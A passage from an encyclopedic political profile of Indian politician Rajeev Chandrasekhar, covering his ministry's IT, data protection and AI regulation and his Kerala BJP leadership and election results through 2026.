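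The second amendment, of 6 April 2023, covered online gaming and provided for a central government fact-check unit. If the unit identified a post about the government's business as "fake or false or misleading", platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to carry it. A platform that kept the post risked losing its safe harbour, the legal protection from lawsuits over what its users write.

Chandrasekhar denied that this was censorship. He argued that the government needed to counter false claims about its work, and that a platform could still leave a post up and defend it in court. But a platform gains almost nothing from defending a user's post and may lose a great deal, so most would delete it. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) adds that the unit would probably consist entirely of government appointees, who would be judging claims about the government.

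The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. The two judges hearing the case disagreed on 31 January 2024, so it went to a third. While it was pending, the government named its press office's fact-checkers as the unit on 20 March, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment the next day.

The third judge decided against the government on 20 September, Bose reported in *Bombay High Court strikes down amended IT Rules as unconstitutional*. The court issued its final order on 26 September, declaring the rule "unconstitutional", according to Outlook Business' *Bombay HC Calls IT Rules Amendment on Fake News Unconstitutional*. SabrangIndia reports in *By striking down the IT (Amendment) Rules, 2023 as unconstitutional* that the court found the rule violated the rights to equality, free expression and the practice of a trade.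 The court also held that the rule went beyond the powers Parliament had given the ministry in the Information Technology Act.

This was the clearest legal defeat for a measure Chandrasekhar had championed, although it came three months after he left office. It was also awkward, because he had gone to court in 2013 to challenge vague limits on online speech.

### The data protection act

Chandrasekhar had sat on the parliamentary committee that examined an earlier privacy bill. The government withdrew that bill in August 2022 and published a much shorter draft in November. Vaishnaw introduced the final version in the Lok Sabha on 3 August 2023, both houses passed it within a week, and it became the Digital Personal Data Protection Act on 11 August. Chandrasekhar mainly ran consultations and explained the bill, so the act was more his ministry's work than his own.

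The act requires a company to get consent before using someone's personal data, except for listed purposes. The company must explain what it wants the data for, protect it, report breaches and erase it when it is no longer needed. A Data Protection Board can impose fines of up to Rs 250 crore. Chandrasekhar said the law would protect citizens, leave room for innovation and give the state lawful access to data in emergencies and for national security.

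Critics focused on the last of these aims. The central government can exempt any of its own agencies from the act on grounds such as security and public order, and it also appoints the board. The act therefore protects people far better from a shopping app than from the state, which is a serious gap in a law that followed from the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy ruling.

The act could not take practical effect without detailed rules. In September 2023 Chandrasekhar said he expected the rules and the board to be ready within about thirty days. The government issued the rules in November 2025, and companies have until May 2027 to comply with the main duties, according to India Briefing's *India DPDP Act Compliance 2027* (2026). His forecast for the rules was off by about two years, though as a junior minister he did not control the timetable.

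### The Digital India Act

The proposal most closely associated with Chandrasekhar, a Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000, never became a bill. He presented its principles in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023, arguing that the old law dated from a time when the internet had few kinds of intermediary and few kinds of harm. The new law would have set different duties for different services, such as social networks, online shops and search engines, and created a faster way to settle disputes.

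In the presentation, he also asked whether platforms should have safe harbour at all. Safe harbour protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users write, so a platform can profit from harmful posts at little legal risk. If platforms lost that protection, their safest response would be to remove much more of what users write.

The proposal is hard to assess further because MeitY published slides and held consultations but released no draft text. By late 2023 Chandrasekhar was saying there was not enough time to pass the law before the 2024 election. No bill had reached Parliament when he left office. The 2000 act and the VPN directions issued under it were still in force in mid-2026.

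### AI, April 2023 to March 2024

MeitY's position on AI changed several times in less than a year. On 5 April 2023 it told Parliament in a written reply that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. Press reports attributed the reply to Vaishnaw, not Chandrasekhar. In June Chandrasekhar told reporters that the government would regulate AI, as it would other new technologies, to protect users from harm.

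On 1 and 2 November he represented India at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. India joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration that recognised the risks of the most capable AI systems and promised to cooperate on them. From 12 to 14 December New Delhi hosted the annual summit of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that India was about to chair. Modi opened the meeting, and Chandrasekhar took part and publicised the declaration the group's members adopted. Neither declaration committed India to specific action.

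His most contested act on AI came in early 2024. A journalist had asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Modi's policies were fascist, and Chandrasekhar denounced its handling of the question. On 1 March MeitY issued an advisory that, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), required platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such systems as fallible, warn users through a pop-up and embed metadata in AI-generated content so officials could trace it.

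Start-ups feared that they would need a permit for every new model. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the permission requirement applied only to large platforms and "will not apply to startups", according to Deccan Herald's *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term*. This calmed some people, but the advisory itself contained no such exemption. The law firm AZB & Partners (2024) pointed out that the law defined neither "start-up" nor the "significant and large platforms" he mentioned, and that some start-ups have many users.

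The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2024) noted that the advisory did not define an "under-tested" model, identify which platforms it covered or explain what would happen to a company that ignored it. Almost every AI model is unreliable to some degree, so the advisory, read literally, would have covered the whole industry.

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. According to Lexplosion's *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, the new version no longer required companies to get permission or to file a report by 16 March, but it kept most of the other duties. Removing the permission requirement for everyone solved the start-ups' problem. The new version applied to all intermediaries and platforms, without Chandrasekhar's distinction between large and small companies.

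### Skills

The skills ministry, which Pradhan headed throughout Chandrasekhar's term, received much less attention, although it spent large sums on training. Its main scheme was the Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), which had paid for short vocational courses and certified existing skills since 2015. The scheme's third version began in January 2021, six months before Chandrasekhar arrived, and ended in March 2022. The fourth followed during his term.

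India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported on the first three versions in December 2025. Those versions had certified about 11 million people. About 5.6 million of them had taken courses meant to lead to a job, and 41 per cent of that group, about 2.3 million, had found one through the scheme. The auditor also found missing or invalid bank details for the great majority of participants in the second and third versions, so even these totals may be unreliable.

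Chandrasekhar was in office for only the last nine months of that period, so the placement rate mostly reflects his predecessors' work. The fourth version would be a fairer test of his own work, but the ministry stopped tracking placements under it. The ministry said trainees should be free to choose their own careers, though it could have counted how many found work without limiting that choice.

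## Elections and party leadership in Kerala, 2024 to 2026

State legislators had sent Chandrasekhar to the Rajya Sabha three times, but he had never run in a direct election until 2024, when he stood in Kerala, a difficult state for the BJP. Two alliances have taken turns governing Kerala for decades: the Left Democratic Front (LDF), led by the Communist Party of India (Marxist), and the United Democratic Front (UDF), led by the Congress. The BJP usually came third. Before 2024 it had won only one assembly seat there, Nemom in the capital, Thiruvananthapuram, in 2016, and it lost that seat in 2021.

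Each seat in Kerala goes to the candidate with the most votes, so a party with a tenth of the vote spread across the state can win no seats. Muslims and Christians make up about 45 per cent of the population, and few of them vote for the BJP. The party needed either new groups of voters or a few places where its support was concentrated enough to beat two rivals.

### The 2024 race against Tharoor

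Chandrasekhar ran for the Lok Sabha in Thiruvananthapuram in 2024, while still a minister. His opponents included Shashi Tharoor of the Congress, a former United Nations official who had held the seat since 2009. Tharoor won by 358,155 votes to 342,078, a margin of 16,077, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Election to Parliamentary Constituencies* (2024). Pannian Ravindran of the Communist Party of India, part of the Left Democratic Front, came third with 247,648.

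In 2019 the BJP's candidate, Kummanam Rajasekharan, had won 316,142 votes and lost by 99,989. Chandrasekhar won about 26,000 more votes than Rajasekharan, and Tharoor won about 58,000 fewer than in 2019, so Tharoor's decline accounts for more than two-thirds of the drop in the margin. The totals don't show whether any of Tharoor's former voters moved to Chandrasekhar.

The comparison with 2019 also makes Chandrasekhar's result look slightly better than it was. In 2014 the BJP's O. Rajagopal lost to Tharoor by 15,470 votes, a slightly smaller margin than Chandrasekhar's, according to Onmanorama's *Thiruvananthapuram Election Results* (2024). Chandrasekhar returned the party to roughly the margin of defeat it had ten years earlier, though he won far more votes than Rajagopal had.

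The constituency contains seven assembly segments, each of which elects its own member to the state assembly. Kerala Kaumudi (2024) published the votes cast on machines in each of them:

| Segment | Chandrasekhar | Tharoor | Ravindran | Chandrasekhar's lead over Tharoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemom | 61,227 | 39,101 | 33,322 | +22,126 |
| Kazhakoottam | 50,444 | 39,602 | 34,382 | +10,842 |
| Vattiyoorkavu | 53,025 | 44,863 | 28,336 | +8,162 |
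| Thiruvananthapuram | 43,755 | 48,296 | 27,076 | −4,541 |
| Parassala | 45,957 | 59,026 | 46,654 | −13,069 |
| Kovalam | 47,376 | 64,042 | 39,137 | −16,666 |
| Neyyattinkara | 36,136 | 58,749 | 35,526 | −22,613 |

He trailed in Neyyattinkara by almost exactly as much as he led in Nemom. Kerala Kaumudi credits Tharoor's win to the southern coastal belt, where many fishing families are Christian or Muslim. The southern segments also include inland towns and villages, so the table is clearer evidence of his weakness in the south than of weakness on the coast. The newspaper adds that the BJP had never been so well placed in three segments, but according to Onmanorama, Rajagopal led in four in 2014.

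Chandrasekhar had tried to win over the coast. He ran on development, portrayed Tharoor as an MP who got little done, and used his position as a minister to suggest that he could quickly solve old problems such as sea erosion. Onmanorama called his selection a "masterstroke" because his business success and cosmopolitan manner nearly matched Tharoor's appeal. That may explain his strength in the city, but it did not help him enough in the south, where Tharoor's support had survived two earlier BJP challenges.

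On 9 June 2024, the day Modi's new government took office without him, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that his 18 years of public service were ending and that he had not intended to end them as a losing candidate. News outlets reported that he was leaving public life, which was a reasonable reading of the post. He never resigned from the party, and he deleted the post the same day, explaining that he had meant his time as a member of Parliament and minister and that he would keep working for the BJP.

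### An outsider as state president

The BJP made him its Kerala president in March 2025, with local elections due that year and an assembly election the next. He replaced K. Surendran, who had held the post since 2020. ThePrint's *Eye on local, assembly polls & ‘new Kerala’ aspiration* (2025) links the change to Chandrasekhar's performance in 2024 and to factional fighting during a by-election in the town of Palakkad.

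The main objection to him was that he was an outsider. His family came from Kerala, but he had built his businesses elsewhere and represented Karnataka for 18 years. Lokmat Times' *Rajeev Chandrasekhar in focus as BJP navigates Kerala’s political landscape* (2026) notes that people had long seen him this way. The label fit his experience, although he had been vice-chairman of the BJP's alliance in Kerala since 2016.

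The national leadership may have wanted an outsider. Deccan Herald interpreted the choice of Chandrasekhar, who belonged to none of the state party's factions, as a "deliberate reset". A president without a faction can appoint people from all of them, but he has fewer allies when the factions disagree with him.

His wealth may also have appealed to the party. Several senior BJP leaders in Kerala had faced financial allegations, and The Week (2026) reports that some observers thought the party picked him because he was too rich to need its funds. This is speculation, and his wealth alone could not prevent disputes over how others handled the party's money.

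### Winning the capital's city council

The local elections of December 2025 gave him his first clear success. The BJP-led alliance won 50 of the 101 wards on the Thiruvananthapuram city corporation, up from about 35, while the LDF won 29 and the UDF 19. With an independent's support, the BJP's V. V. Rajesh became mayor later that month, ending more than four decades of left-wing control.

Chandrasekhar led the campaign and deserves some of the credit for the BJP's large gain of about 15 wards. But he inherited a strong local party, which had been the second-largest group on the council since 2015. The LDF was also losing support across Kerala, where the UDF won most of the local bodies. The BJP's advance was much greater in the capital than in the state as a whole.

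### Three seats in the assembly

Kerala held its assembly election on 9 April 2026 and counted the votes in May. Chandrasekhar ran in Nemom, the segment where he had done best two years earlier. His main opponent was V. Sivankutty of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), the education minister in the outgoing LDF government, who had taken the seat from the BJP in 2021.

Chandrasekhar won with 57,192 votes (40.75 per cent), 4,978 more than Sivankutty's 52,214, according to ECI's *General Election to Assembly Constituencies* (2026). K. S. Sabarinadhan of the Congress received 29,730.

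The three-way contest helped him, since nearly 82,000 people voted for one of his two main opponents. His total in Nemom had also fallen from 61,227 in 2024 to 56,270, while the left's had risen from 33,322 to 51,369, counting only machine votes as the 2024 segment figures did. Sivankutty was a stronger opponent there than Ravindran had been. The previous assembly election is probably a fairer comparison. The BJP won about 51,900 votes in Nemom that year and lost by just under 4,000. Chandrasekhar won over 5,000 more votes than that, in a year when the state swung to the Congress and its allies.

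The BJP won two other seats, according to ECI figures. V. Muraleedharan, a former national minister and state party president, won Kazhakoottam by only 428 votes. Chandrasekhar had led there by more than 10,000 votes in 2024. The party did not win Vattiyoorkavu, the third segment he had carried that year. B. B. Gopakumar won Chathannoor, in the neighbouring district of Kollam, by 4,398 votes. He had finished second there in both 2016 and 2021, so his victory owed much to work that began before Chandrasekhar became president.

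The BJP won three seats, its best result in a Kerala assembly election, with 11.42 per cent of the state vote. In 2021 it had won about 11.3 per cent and no seats. Vote share is a rough measure because it depends partly on how many of the 140 seats a party leaves to its allies, but the BJP mainly turned a similar level of support into seats more efficiently. That is an achievement for a campaign organiser, though a smaller one than the rise from zero to three seats suggests.

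The UDF won the election with 97 seats to the LDF's 35 (ISAS, 2026). V. D. Satheesan of the Congress became chief minister, and the BJP's three members did not affect who governed.

### What he declared to voters

Chandrasekhar's election affidavits have caused disputes in three elections. Every candidate in India must file this sworn statement of income, assets, debts and criminal cases. A candidate who knowingly files a false one risks up to six months in prison, a fine or both. The official who accepts nominations checks that the affidavit is complete but does not investigate whether it is true.

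Critics pointed out that his 2018 Rajya Sabha affidavit did not mention Jupiter Capital. The omission may have an innocent explanation, because three other companies owned almost all of Jupiter's shares. The form asks candidates to list the shares that they and their immediate family hold, but not everything those companies own. This weakness in the rules lets candidates follow the form while telling voters little about their main business, though Chandrasekhar could have named the company anyway.

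In a 2024 affidavit, Chandrasekhar declared taxable income of Rs 680 for 2021-22, a year in which he sat in Parliament and became a minister. Congress and LDF politicians complained that the affidavit could not be accurate and that he had concealed assets. Chandrasekhar replied that he had made losses during the Covid pandemic. Taxable income is what remains after permitted deductions and losses, so a rich man can lawfully report almost none in a bad year. His explanation is plausible, but only his tax records could confirm it.

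The Election Commission asked the Central Board of Direct Taxes, which runs India's income tax system, to check the affidavit for discrepancies. The board's conclusions are not public. Such a request is a routine way to handle a complaint and does not imply that the commission believed it. The Kerala High Court declined to intervene before the vote because Indian law requires objections to a nomination to be raised through an election petition, a lawsuit that asks a court to cancel a result. Chandrasekhar lost the election, so his opponents had no reason to file one against him.

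During the 2026 campaign, opponents complained that Chandrasekhar had left a house in Bengaluru out of his affidavit. Officials found his papers in order and allowed him to stand, but this did not settle the complaint. After the election, Sabarinadhan, who had finished third in Nemom, petitioned the High Court to void the result.

*Rajeev Chandrasekhar’s election challenged, Sabarinadhan tells court Rs 91 cr assets undeclared* (Chandrashekar and Raju, 2026) reports Sabarinadhan's allegations that Chandrasekhar did not declare property worth Rs 91.64 crore, understated the book value of his shares in several companies, and concealed a debt to IFCI, a state-owned lender, that could exceed Rs 200 crore with interest. Sabarinadhan argues that the omissions kept voters in a largely middle-class and farming constituency from judging the candidate's finances, and that officials should not have accepted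 the nomination.

The sums are large enough to matter if he can prove them. The Supreme Court has upheld the cancellation of an election over undisclosed assets, but it ruled in 2024 that a candidate need not declare every possession and that an omission must be substantial. Property worth Rs 91 crore is clearly substantial, but it may be harder to establish who owns it and who owes the debt. If the property and debt belong to companies Chandrasekhar controls, he may have had no duty to list them as his own, and the case would return to the problem with the 2018 affidavit.

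The 31 July date that Chandrashekar and Raju give for the filing of Sabarinadhan's petition was probably the date of a hearing, because the law allows only 45 days after the result to file. Praisy Thomas (2026), in *Kerala Assembly Elections 2026*, reports that Justice Ziyad Rahman heard the matter that day and listed it again for 18 August. The court was also considering challenges to five other winners from all the main parties, Muraleedharan among them, so the existence of a petition is little evidence of its strength.

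No authority is known to have found any of Chandrasekhar's affidavits false. None is known to have cleared them after a full investigation either.

### Rivals, the RSS and 2029

By 22 May, Chandrasekhar and Muraleedharan both wanted to lead the party's three assembly members, and the party could not agree on a choice, according to South First's *Three seats, one post* (2026). Madhyamam's *Rajeev vs Muraleedharan* reports that Chandrasekhar opposed a proposal to appoint Muraleedharan. Chandrasekhar had a reasonable claim as state president, but Muraleedharan had spent much longer in Kerala politics and led one of the factions that Chandrasekhar was supposed to stand above.

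By July the party also faced a controversy over its funds, which The Week described as a test of Chandrasekhar's leadership. Newspapers then reported that members of the state party's core committee had criticised S. Suresh, a party general secretary. Chandrasekhar called the reports "completely false and factually incorrect", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Kerala BJP Chief Slams Media Reports on Party’s Core Committee Meet* (2026), and said that the national and state leaderships had full confidence in Suresh. The committee meets in private, so outsiders cannot easily check his denial.

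He backed Suresh again a few weeks later. In early September he divided the state party into two regions, its first such division, to prepare for the 2029 Lok Sabha election. According to Kerala Kaumudi's *BJP’s Kerala master plan* (2026), M. T. Ramesh, another general secretary, took charge of seven northern districts and Suresh took charge of the south. All three of the party's assembly seats are in the south. A third colleague, Anoop Antony, was likely to be central to coordinating the campaign, according to South First (2026).

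The BJP's national leadership intervened in the reorganisation, kept several key figures in place and tried to address discontent over recent decisions, according to Ratheesh Ravi's (2026) report *പട്ടിക വെട്ടി* in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi. According to the headline, the list of changes had been cut and Chandrasekhar was trying to preserve his influence.

Biju Chandrasekhar (2026), in *ബി.ജെ.പി നേതൃത്വത്തിൽ ആർ.എസ്.എസിന് അമർഷം*, reports that the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew, also objected to the state leadership acting without serious consultation. The RSS supplies many of the BJP's campaign volunteers, so its displeasure could harm the party more than a quarrel among office-holders. But this is a newspaper's account of private discontent, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar has rejected similar stories. In Metro Vaartha's *Kerala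 BJP chief rejects reports of discontent among leaders over party revamp*, he says that new faces in party posts are natural and that the leaders are working as a team.

Changes in the national party probably weakened his position. Surendran, whom he had replaced, became a national secretary, and Mathrubhumi expected the appointment to give Muraleedharan's faction the upper hand in Kerala. On 23 September the party also replaced Prakash Javadekar, its national supervisor for the state, with M. Nagaraja (Muhammed, 2026, *ജാവദേക്കറെ മാറ്റി*). That change was part of a reshuffle covering many states, so it is poor evidence of how the party judged Chandrasekhar himself.

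Under his plan for 2029, "Mission '29", the BJP aims to win four of Kerala's Lok Sabha seats, according to Biju Chandrasekhar's July 2026 report in Madhyamam. The party won its first, Thrissur, in 2024, but took none of the assembly seats there in 2026. To reach four, it would have to win at least three Lok Sabha seats it has never held.

The party intends to put likely candidates in charge of their constituencies well before the vote. Kerala Kaumudi's *‘Master Plan’ to capture Keralam in 2029* (2026) lists Chandrasekhar for Thiruvananthapuram, which suggests he will run there again. Starting early would give him time to work in the southern segments, where he lost in 2024 after a campaign of only a few weeks.

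He was still state president on 8 October 2026, when he pressed Satheesan to respond to a remark attributed to the Congress's national leadership that Kerala's government had not been "legally" elected. The Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026) reported the demand the next morning.
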